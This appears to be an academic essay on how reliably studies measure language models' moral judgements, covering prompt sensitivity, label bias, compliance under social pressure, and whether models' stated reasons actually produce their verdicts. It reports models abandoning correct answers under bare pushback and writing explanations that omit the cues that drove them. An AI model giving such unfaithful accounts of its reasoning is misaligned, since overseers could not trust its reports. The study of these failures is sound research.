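Himmelreich ran the original trolley prompt on GPT-4o on 5 March 2026 and again on 14 March. The model version, settings and wording were the same, but the share of yes answers fell from 30.3 to 14 per cent. The second run had only 100 answers, so its share has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The 16.3-point drop is more than four times that, which is hard to explain by chance.

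Most of the change was in how often GPT-4o gave a clear answer, which fell from 51 to 31 per cent of the total. The share of clear answers that were yes also fell, from 59 to 45 per cent, but the second run had only 31 clear answers, so a fall of that size could easily be chance. The data therefore leave open whether GPT-4o became less likely to say yes about the lever when it gave a clear answer.

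Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed its safety filters or some other part of the software around the model. OpenAI returns a "system fingerprint" with every answer, a code that identifies the configuration that produced it. Himmelreich did not record the code and recommends that others do. Two researchers who use the same model name and version number may still be testing different systems, and results from one day may not hold the following week.

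### "Should I" and "is it permissible"

Himmelreich calls the reworded prompts semantically equivalent, but this is wrong for the neutral prompt. "Should I pull the lever?" and "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?" are different moral questions. Someone who thinks a bystander may pull the lever but has no duty to could consistently answer no to the first and yes to the second. "Should I" is also a request for advice, and a model might sensibly be more careful about telling a stranger to kill than about discussing whether killing is ever permissible. Some of GPT-4o's jump from 14 to 99 per cent may therefore be a reasonable response to a different question.

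It can't be the whole explanation, because the described prompt also asked "Should I pull the lever?" and GPT-4o said yes every time. This result also counts against Himmelreich's suggestion that "should I" triggered the refusals. GPT-4o may instead have been reacting to the request for the number of deaths, which is missing from both the described and neutral prompts as the supplement prints them.

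The footbridge dilemma provides a more direct check. Anything someone should do is also permissible, so a consistent respondent will say "permissible" at least as often as "should". But o3 said the user should push the man in 43 per cent of its answers when the prompt described the story, and said pushing was permissible in only 9 per cent when a neutral prompt named it. For o3-mini the figures were 71 and 53 per cent. The difference between the two questions can't explain a gap in this direction. The gap probably comes from describing the story instead of naming it, perhaps because the name "footbridge dilemma" calls up the standard discussion, in which most people refuse to push.

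When Himmelreich asked "Should you pull the lever?", GPT-4o's non-answers nearly vanished, but it said no 59 per cent of the time and yes only 38 per cent. So a prompt that removes the refusals does not always produce a utilitarian answer. A fuller experiment would test every combination of the three changes (named or described, "should" or "permissible", with or without the death count). It would need eight prompts, or 800 requests per model at 100 each, and would show how much each change affects the answers.

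### Labels and positions

Whether an option is called "Case 1" or "(A)" is morally irrelevant. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) changed these labels in self-driving-car dilemmas from an earlier study by Takemoto, who had reported that models' preferences were broadly similar to people's. With "Case 1" and "Case 2", the small model Llama 2 7B split its valid answers 53 to 47 between the two options. With "(A)" and "(B)", almost every valid answer was "(B)", and nearly all of the model's apparent preferences reversed.

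A model that always chooses the same option can appear to have moral preferences. Oh and Demberg traced this to the way Takemoto's program generated the scenarios. Choosing the first option spared the larger group in 6,256 scenarios and the smaller group in 2,086, so a model that always answered "Case 1" would seem to favour saving more lives 75 per cent of the time. It would also seem to prefer pets to humans. When Oh and Demberg balanced the data, two versions of the open model OLMo chose "Case 2" in 96 and 99 per cent of scenarios and showed almost no preference on many of the dimensions.

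They then tested four models on 16 versions of the prompt, eight with each pair of labels. The versions reversed the options, changed the punctuation between sections or rephrased the instructions. The first two columns of figures show the average share of answers that differed from those given to the original prompt.

| | Changed, "Case 1/2" (%) | Changed, "(A)/(B)" (%) | Same answer in all 16 (%) |
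|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.8 | 57.8 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 19.7 | 41.3 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.1 | 41.6 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.4 | 25.4 | 12.6 |

The figures in the last column look very bad partly because the test is so strict. Llama 3.1 70B changed about 21 per cent of its answers in an average version. If those changes had fallen on the scenarios at random, only about 3 per cent of scenarios (0.79¹⁵) would have kept the same answer in all 15 versions. The actual figure was four times that, so some scenarios had much steadier answers than others. The model was steadiest when choosing between more and fewer lives, or between humans and pets.

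Some of the changes may also be ordinary sampling noise. Oh and Demberg used a temperature of 0.6, and their table doesn't show how often an answer changed when they ran the original prompt again. In one version, they asked which case was "better for you" instead of "better for autonomous driving", which is arguably a different question.

As a control, Oh and Demberg used cases in which one option killed people and the other spared them. The models did well on these across the different prompts, so they could follow the instructions. The results support the claim that, for these older and mostly small models, a label could outweigh the moral content when the choice was difficult, which makes results from an unbalanced design unreliable. This claim is narrower than Oh and Demberg's conclusion that the models lack the capability for moral reasoning in dilemmas.

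### Changes that might deserve to matter

The right response to a change in context is less obvious. Sauter and Schirmer found that the 22 models they tested became more willing to break a moral rule when a scenario stressed the benefits, described suffering vividly or involved a relative. They also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the scenarios, and people's answers shifted too. Replacing a stranger with someone close had the largest effect on people, at 12.2 percentage points, followed by vivid suffering (10.5) and explicit benefits (8.3). Most models responded most strongly to explicit benefits.

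Whether each shift is a fault depends on one's moral theory. A strict utilitarian counts a stranger's life and a brother's equally and would object to the shift towards family, but many people think that we owe our families more. Better outcomes matter on almost any moral theory, but Sauter and Schirmer designed the additions to leave the core outcomes unchanged, so a model that had already worked out the benefits from the original story had no new reason to change its answer. The shifts after vivid descriptions are the most doubtful. "Terrified screams" may indicate how much people are suffering, or may only make the same suffering harder to ignore. A shift of 5 to 15 points could therefore reflect good judgement or a tendency to follow whatever the prompt emphasises.

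In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added emotions that had no bearing on the act being judged. They inserted phrases like "Feeling relief" or "Feeling sadness" into 4,678 contested situations from Reddit, such as cutting a teenage daughter off from the internet. Seven models rated each act from 1 (a clear violation) to 7 (entirely acceptable). Positive emotions generally raised the ratings and negative ones lowered them. Ratings from Qwen-3-8B, the most susceptible model, rose by an average of 1.21 points with positive emotions and fell by an average of 1.15 with negative ones, while those from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash shifted much less. Human annotators showed no such systematic shift.

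The emotions were sometimes relevant, though. One template, "Out of [emotion]", states a motive, and many people judge an act done out of compassion differently from the same act done out of disgust. Remorse raised the ratings although it is a negative emotion, which makes sense if it shows that the narrator recognises a fault.

A second test largely avoids this problem. It used groups of four claims about what someone deserves, two reasonable and two unreasonable. For example, it is reasonable to expect one's boyfriend to pay for dinner because it is an anniversary, but unreasonable to expect it because his brother has just died. All four claims in a group received the same emotions, so the emotions gave no reason to rank an unreasonable claim above a reasonable one. They still reversed the ranking in up to 20 per cent of cases, which is a fault on nearly any moral view.

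Pushback from a user should matter when it contains a reason. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) tested pushback that contained none. It gave nine models factual and moral questions with two options, then added a claim that experts or most people favoured one of them. On factual questions, the models corrected 40.2 per cent of their wrong answers when the claim favoured the right answer, and abandoned 31.8 per cent of their right answers when it favoured the wrong one. On moral questions, the rates were 36.8 and 37.1 per cent. Kim and Flanigan call this directional blindness, because the models followed pressure towards right and wrong answers almost equally often.

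This conclusion is less secure than it looks, because before any pressure the models chose the official moral answer only 50.3 per cent of the time, which is about chance. The questions came from ETHICS, on which Thomas and colleagues' four models scored between 88 and 95 per cent without demonstrations, though perhaps on a different selection of items. If a model's first answers are unrelated to the official ones, pushing it towards the official answer is the same treatment as pushing it away, and we should expect equal rates. Kim and Flanigan repeated the analysis on questions where at least seven models agreed, but agreement among models doesn't ensure that their answers match the official ones.

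GPT-4o changed its moral answer 13 to 15 per cent of the time after a bare endorsement, and GPT-4o-mini did so 62 to 68 per cent of the time. A small shift may be sensible, since an expert's opinion can be a reason to reconsider. But a model that changes most of its moral answers when told that a majority disagrees doesn't have much of a moral outlook to measure.

### Averaging over prompts

People who think models have moral leanings can accept nearly all of this. They reply that researchers should average over many prompts and report the spread, as Scherrer and colleagues did with six forms of each question. Sauter and Schirmer repeated each form ten times, for a total of 60 answers per scenario.

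Himmelreich gives a similar rationale for using several prompts. If different prompts measure the same disposition, their results should converge, and convergence is some evidence that the disposition exists. On the trolley problem, o3-mini answered yes every time to all four prompts in the table. GPT-4o answered yes 14, 14, 100 and 99 per cent of the time, so its average of 57 per cent is far from its result on any single prompt.

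In the earlier notation, with each wording w given a weight π(w), the average is:

Σ π(w) × P(k | d, w, e)

The average depends on how the prompts are weighted as well as on the answers. GPT-4o's 57 per cent comes from weighting the four prompts equally. If a researcher added three more paraphrases that also produced 14 per cent, the average would fall to 38 per cent, although the model would be the same. Treating the four prompts as a random sample from a larger set gives a standard deviation of 49 points and a standard error of about 25, and sending each prompt another thousand times would hardly reduce the standard error. Such an average estimates how the model would answer a prompt drawn from the researcher's collection. It estimates what the model will tell users only if the collection resembles what they ask, and few users ask for one-word answers to trolley problems.

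As with disputed codes, comparisons are safer than absolute scores, because a bias towards "(B)" cancels out if it is equally strong in both versions of a scenario. Sauter and Schirmer's shifts are comparisons of this kind, so they are more trustworthy than the scores behind them. But Oh and Demberg's results suggest that the bias may be weaker where the moral choice is clearer.

Averaging across different orders of the options is easy to justify, because the order carries no moral information. Averaging "should" with "permissible" mixes answers to two different questions, and a wide gap between them may be a finding about the model's ethics. Non-answers also need separate treatment, because a prompt that mostly produces refusals adds a very uncertain number to the average. The most useful report would give the yes, no and non-answer shares for each prompt, with the date, alongside the average.

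## Do the stated reasons produce the verdict?

Suppose a model always permits Heinz's theft, regardless of the wording, the order of the options or the date of the test, and always gives the same reason, that a human life comes before property. Its answers would pass every stability check, but the reason might still have played no part in producing the verdict.

### What faithfulness requires

A stated reason is faithful if it is the one that produced the verdict. Plausibility, consistency and coding accuracy are easy to mistake for faithfulness. An explanation is plausible if readers find it convincing, and consistent if its reasons support its verdict. The mismatches between stage and action cast doubt on consistency. Coding is accurate if the coder chose the right category for the words.

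Suppose a researcher shows a model four demonstrations that all end in "permissible", then asks about Heinz. The model writes:

> A human life comes before property, whoever's life it is. Permissible.

Every coder assigns this rationale to Stage 6, it supports the verdict, and most readers find it plausible. But suppose the model would have written "permissible" after any rationale, because all four demonstrations ended that way. Then the rationale did not affect the verdict. The coding and the count of Stage 6 rationales would still be correct, but it would be false to say that the model judged the theft permissible because it puts life before property.

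A stated reason can be faithful in two ways. The written sentence may influence the verdict, because the model processes its own earlier words as it continues. Or the computation inside the model may rely on a consideration, such as the value of life, and produce both the sentence and the verdict. The sentence is then an accurate report, even though deleting it would not change the verdict. Reasons given after the decision, as in one of Samway and colleagues' conditions, can be faithful only in this second way.

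### Influences that explanations leave out

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' explanations accurately report what drives their answers. They added irrelevant cues to the prompts, then checked whether the explanations mentioned them. In one condition, they ordered the options so that the correct answer in every demonstration was "(A)". The models' answers shifted towards "(A)", but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Kasat and colleagues describe these explanations as fluent justifications that did not correspond to what had driven the answers.

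In few-shot moral tests too, a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict. If the last four demonstrations all answer "permissible", they can push the model towards the same answer, and it can still write a paragraph about the right to life. A coder will classify that paragraph by the moral reason it states, because coding schemes for moral reasons have no category for repeating the previous answers.

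Chen and colleagues extended the finding in 2025 to models trained to reason at length. Kasat and colleagues report that even Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 routinely wrote reasoning that did not reflect how they had reached their answers. Newer models have replaced both. Chains of thought do sometimes reveal what influenced an answer. For instance, when examples favoured right-handed people, Grok described the pattern in its reasoning.

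These experiments show that an explanation is incomplete when it omits a cue that changed the answer. The reasons the model did give may also have affected the answer.

### Planting a wrong argument

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) tested whether a model's written reasoning influences its answer. They collected 7,186 problems and had OpenAI's o3 write a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer to each. They placed this argument at the start of the tested model's chain of thought, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. They then compared the result with a run without the inserted argument.

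An output had to meet two conditions to count as faithful:

- **Stance consistency:** in both runs, the reasoning, any further explanation and the final answer all support the same option, unless the model openly says what was wrong with the earlier part.
- **Causal influence:** the planted argument changes which option the model's later reasoning or final answer supports.

Across twelve open models, 49.7 per cent of the outputs failed. In most failures, the text after the planted argument was inconsistent. A model might start from an argument for option B and then answer A without explaining the change, which Han and colleagues call a silent correction. Inconsistency was comparatively rare in the unedited runs, so the 49.7 per cent figure does not measure how often ordinary explanations are unfaithful.

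Under the definition of causal influence as printed, a model can also reason well and still fail. If it points out the flaw in the planted argument and returns to its original answer, its later reasoning and its answer both support the same option as before, so the output doesn't meet the condition. Failures of causal influence were less common than inconsistencies, so such cases probably account for only part of the 49.7 per cent.

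The share of faithful outputs ranged from 26.1 per cent for Magistral-Small to 73.3 per cent for Qwen3-32B. Training seemed to matter more than model size. Han and colleagues compared versions of two model families trained on worked examples with versions that had also received reinforcement learning, which mainly rewards correct final answers. Reinforcement learning lowered the faithful share from 60 to 46 per cent in one family and from 61 to 51 per cent in the other.

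None of the seven tasks involved moral questions. The faithful share was 24 per cent for writing code, 28 per cent for mathematics and 70 per cent for legal decisions. Han and colleagues think that a model can more easily continue coherently from a planted argument when a task has several defensible ones. If so, moral dilemmas might resemble the legal questions. But a model that accepted any argument about Heinz and changed its verdict to match would get a perfect score for faithfulness, and few people would call that good moral reasoning. Models could also make silent corrections when they answer moral questions, though perhaps at different rates.

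### Moral verdicts with and without thinking

The simplest comparison is between a model's moral verdicts with and without extended reasoning. Madur ran five models with thinking mode on and off and compared the majority verdict and the majority choice of ethical framework in each of the 100 scenarios.

| Model | Verdict changed (%) | Framework changed (%) | Average length of thinking (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
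| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 9 | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 | 10 | 532 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 11 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8 | 19 | 912 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9 | 15 | 2,639 |

A token is a word or word fragment, so Claude's "thinking" was typically only a sentence or two. Gemini's "off" setting still allowed a little reasoning.

Madur concludes that thinking changes the label on the rationale more often than it changes the verdict. Some of the difference may be noise. The models chose from six frameworks but only two verdicts, which left more room for the framework to vary. Even within a single mode, a model's three answers to a scenario differed in framework for 4 to 22 scenarios and in verdict for at most 7. The study therefore can't show how many of the framework changes were due to thinking.

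The prompt also asked for the verdict before the framework and the written reasoning. If the models filled in the fields in that order, the reasons in their answers came too late to influence the verdict in either mode. Only the hidden or summarised thinking could have influenced it, and in at least 91 per cent of scenarios the majority verdict was the same without that thinking. This doesn't prove that the thinking had no effect, because a model could reach the same verdict in two different ways.

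Madur compared the framework labels with the thinking text by counting typical words such as "utilitarian". The two matched at least 90 per cent of the time for DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen, 58 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 24 per cent for Claude. But only 25 of Claude's 286 thinking texts contained any of the words, and some companies release only summaries of the thinking. Madur treats the comparison as a rough check. It measures only whether two pieces of text are consistent, so it can't show what produced the verdict.

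In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) found that models facing dilemmas about honesty recommended it more often when they reasoned first. In one dilemma, a manager praises an employee for a colleague's analysis, and the employee would lose a raise by correcting the mistake. To test whether the written reasoning explained the increase in honesty, Yuan and colleagues took a sample of Gemma 3 27B's reasoning, half of it ending in honesty and half in deception. They cut each text before it revealed the decision and asked Gemini 3 Flash to predict the outcome.

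Gemini correctly predicted the verdict for about 97 per cent of the texts that ended in honesty and 53 per cent of those that ended in deception. Because it wrongly predicted deception for only about 3 per cent of the honest texts, its predictions of deception were right about 53/(53 + 3), or 95 per cent, of the time. They were therefore more informative than Yuan and colleagues suggest when they describe the 53 per cent figure as no better than chance. About half of the deceptive texts evidently contained some sign of the verdict. The others did not, even though they averaged nearly 1,000 words, and a coder who used them to explain the verdict would probably get it wrong.

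The rise in honesty may not depend entirely on the arguments. In some cases, asking the model to reason led it to the honest answer before it had written any reasoning. Deceptive answers were also less stable than honest ones, and changed more often when the question was paraphrased, a new answer was drawn or noise was added to the model's internal states. Yuan and colleagues suggest that writing any long deliberation tends to move the model towards its more stable answer.

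Other evidence suggests that a reason can help when the model gives it before its answer. *OMIT the Action* (2026) examines omission bias, an undue preference for doing nothing. Having the model state a moral principle before answering reduced the bias more reliably than some other prompts did. The researchers suspect that when a model first gives an answer that favours inaction, its later reasoning may simply rationalise that answer.

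### Frameworks that change from step to step

Giving an answer a single code assumes that one kind of reason led to the verdict. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B reason about 1,200 scenarios in four steps: identify the issue, consider intentions and context, evaluate the case from several perspectives, and reach a judgement. For each step, a judge model divided 100 points among five frameworks: deontology, utilitarianism, virtue ethics and two theories based on agreements between people.

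The leading framework changed in 55 to 58 per cent of moves from one step to the next, and only 16 to 18 per cent of responses kept the same one throughout. All three models leaned towards utilitarianism in the third step. The instruction to consider several perspectives may have encouraged this by prompting the models to weigh harms against benefits.

A change in the leading framework can reflect only a slight shift in emphasis, because the leading framework in a step most often received about 35 of the 100 points. Responses that kept one framework throughout were right 63.8 per cent of the time, compared with 61.8 per cent for those that changed at every step. For Llama, the responses that changed at every step did slightly better.

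Huang and colleagues also report a "faithfulness" score of about 0.19. It measures whether the text justifies each change of framework, which is closer to consistency than to faithfulness as defined here. Human annotators were much more lenient than the judge and found 94 per cent of the changes they checked to be logically justified.

In a separate experiment with six OpenAI models, telling the models to use a single framework in the four-step prompt lowered accuracy from 60.8 to 53.4 per cent. So instructions about how to reason affect verdicts. But because the instruction was part of the prompt, it could have influenced the verdict directly, rather than through the written steps.

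### Looking inside the model

With open models, researchers can study the activations, the numbers that each layer computes as it processes text. They can train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict a label such as "deontological" from these numbers. If the probe succeeds on new cases, the activations contain information about the label. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

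*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work showing that probes can detect moral foundations in a model's activations, particularly in the middle layers. But *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports that models represent the tension in a dilemma rather than a settled judgement. A probe that detects both care and fairness in a model's activations for Heinz's story wouldn't show which of them decides the verdict.

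Huang and colleagues trained probes to predict how the judge had divided its points. The probes' error was lower than that of a baseline that used only the step number, by 22 per cent for Llama and 17 per cent for Qwen. The probes used activations from the end of each step, so they may have picked up the words the model had just written. If so, we can learn little from the results about why the model used those words.

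Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, examined individual neurons that responded to 54 moral prompts. Using automatically written descriptions of the neurons, they classed about 5 per cent as concerning ethics. On trolley problems, the most active ethics neuron typically ranked third among the listed neurons, compared with ninth for general dilemmas and role-play. They did not change any activations, and they point out that neither the number of ethics neurons nor their rank measures how much they contribute to a verdict. Many neurons without an ethical label could also carry out moral reasoning jointly, so the small share doesn't mean that ethics is unimportant.

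Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, did intervene on three small models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen. Each scenario came with two questions. One cited a social rule and asked whether the action was acceptable. The other told the model to consider the outcomes and then asked the same thing. Probes distinguished the two kinds of question perfectly on test items written from the same templates as the training items. On 32 newly worded items, a simple keyword detector was right 75 per cent of the time and the probe for Qwen 59 per cent, which could be chance with so few items.

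Shi then steered Qwen by adding the direction found by the probe to its activations. For permissible actions with a rule-based question, this raised the log-odds of "acceptable" by 2.0 on average, enough to raise a probability of 10 per cent to about 46. At a lower strength, the average shift was 1.7, compared with 0.8 and 0.6 for two random directions. The probe's direction therefore did more than disturb the model, although the random directions produced shifts averaging about 40 per cent as large. Overall accuracy rose only from 61.3 to 65.0 per cent, a gain of about nine correct answers out of 240.

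Shi's result is causal evidence about the effect of how the question is framed. Shi measured the probabilities of words such as "acceptable" immediately after the prompt, so the model had written no rationale. The result suggests that an internal trace of rule-based or outcome-based wording can affect a verdict, but we can't conclude from it whether a model that writes about rules reached its verdict because of them.

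*Where Paths Split* comes closer to stated reasons. Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci steered three older models towards utilitarianism or deontology and checked which of the two the model named. With Llama 2 7B, steering towards utilitarianism raised the probability of the utilitarian label from 62 to 84 per cent, and steering towards deontology lowered it to 20 per cent. But with Vicuna, steering towards utilitarianism lowered the probability of that label from 81 to 61 per cent.

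Some of the units to change were chosen by how strongly they aligned with the words "utilitarianism" and "deontology", and success was then measured by whether those words appeared. The method could therefore change the label without changing the reasoning behind it. The main measures also don't include the verdict. To connect the label to the verdict, a study would need to show that the same intervention changes decisions in cases where the two theories disagree.

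Huang and colleagues also steered their two open models, using the difference between responses that kept one framework and responses that switched. Before steering, the consistent responses were slightly more accurate in both models. With steering, this gap grew from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points in Qwen but fell from 1.3 to −0.2 in Llama. The steered models also ran at lower numerical precision than the unsteered ones, which may explain some of the change.

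### Editing the rationale

A more direct experiment would edit the coded rationale. Suppose a model reasons about Heinz, writes that a human life comes before property, and answers "permissible". The researcher deletes the verdict and everything after it, removes any earlier statement of the verdict, and edits the remaining text into several versions. The model then continues each version many times.

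Let R be the original reasoning and R⁻ the same text without the rationale. With the dilemma, wording and demonstrations fixed as before, the effect of the rationale is:

P(permissible | d, w, e, R) − P(permissible | d, w, e, R⁻)

Here are some invented results, with 100 continuations of each version:

| Text before the verdict | "Permissible" (%) |
|---|---|
| Original reasoning | 90 |
| Rationale reworded, same meaning | 89 |
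| A neutral sentence deleted | 87 |
| Rationale deleted | 85 |
| Rationale replaced by an argument against the theft | 30 |

Deleting the rationale lowers the share by 5 points (standard error 4.7), and deleting a neutral sentence lowers it by 3, so there is little evidence that the model needed this rationale. The 60-point drop in the last row shows that the model responds to arguments in its own text, but not that the original argument produced the original verdict, since a model might follow almost any argument placed there. Researchers who report only replacements could therefore overestimate how much the model relied on its own reasons.

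The model should give its verdict immediately after the edited text, because if it can continue reasoning, it may write the deleted rationale again. A second version of the experiment could allow further reasoning and record how often the model restores the rationale. The experiment mostly requires open models, because companies often prevent users from editing the reasoning of closed ones. Han and colleagues tried putting the planted argument in the conversation instead, but the models often treated it as something the user had said.

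*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) describes a related experiment where models faced pressure to break a moral norm. The researchers compared choices made after reasoning with choices made after filler text. In one model, OLMo-3, they also tried simply naming the norm. Reasoning made violations less likely, and naming the norm accounted for about a third of this effect in OLMo-3. But OLMo-3 finished its reasoning within the length limit only 8 per cent of the time. When the researchers quadrupled the limit for 16 scenarios, the decision changed in four.

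A null result is harder to interpret when an answer has several reasons. Suppose the model also writes that Heinz has a duty to his wife, and either reason is enough for the verdict:

| Reasons left in the text | "Permissible" (%) |
|---|---|
| Life before property, and duty to his wife | 90 |
| Life before property only | 90 |
| Duty to his wife only | 89 |
| Neither | 40 |

Deleting both reasons lowers the share by 50 points, but deleting either alone has almost no effect, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither affects the verdict. Three reasons give eight combinations to test and five give 32, so long answers soon require many tests.

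If the share of "permissible" verdicts stays at 90 per cent without the reasons, the model did not need the written text to reach that result. It may still have relied on the value of life, because the dilemma includes the fact that Heinz's wife is dying. To test this, the researcher can change the story so that the drug only relieves a mild rash. If the verdict then changes to "impermissible", the danger to her life affected the verdict, and the original reason may have been accurate. If the model still judges the theft permissible and still writes about saving a life, the reason neither produced the verdict nor accurately described what did.

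### Explanations after the fact

Studies of moral dumbfounding suggest that people, too, often find their reasons after the verdict. Defenders of models can therefore reply that rationales that don't produce the verdict aren't enough to prove that models reason worse about morality than people do. An explanation that comes after the verdict can also be useful. An argument for Heinz's theft can be sound however the model reached its verdict, and a reader can judge it on its merits.

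If people and models both write their reasons after reaching a verdict, a count of consequentialist rationales describes how they justify their verdicts, but not what caused them. This similarity also wouldn't show that people and models reach verdicts in the same way. Yuan and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to become less honest when they have time to deliberate, while the models they tested became more honest. Researchers can delete a sentence from an open model's reasoning and run it again, which they can't do with a person, so they have less excuse for assuming that the model's stated reasons produced its verdict.
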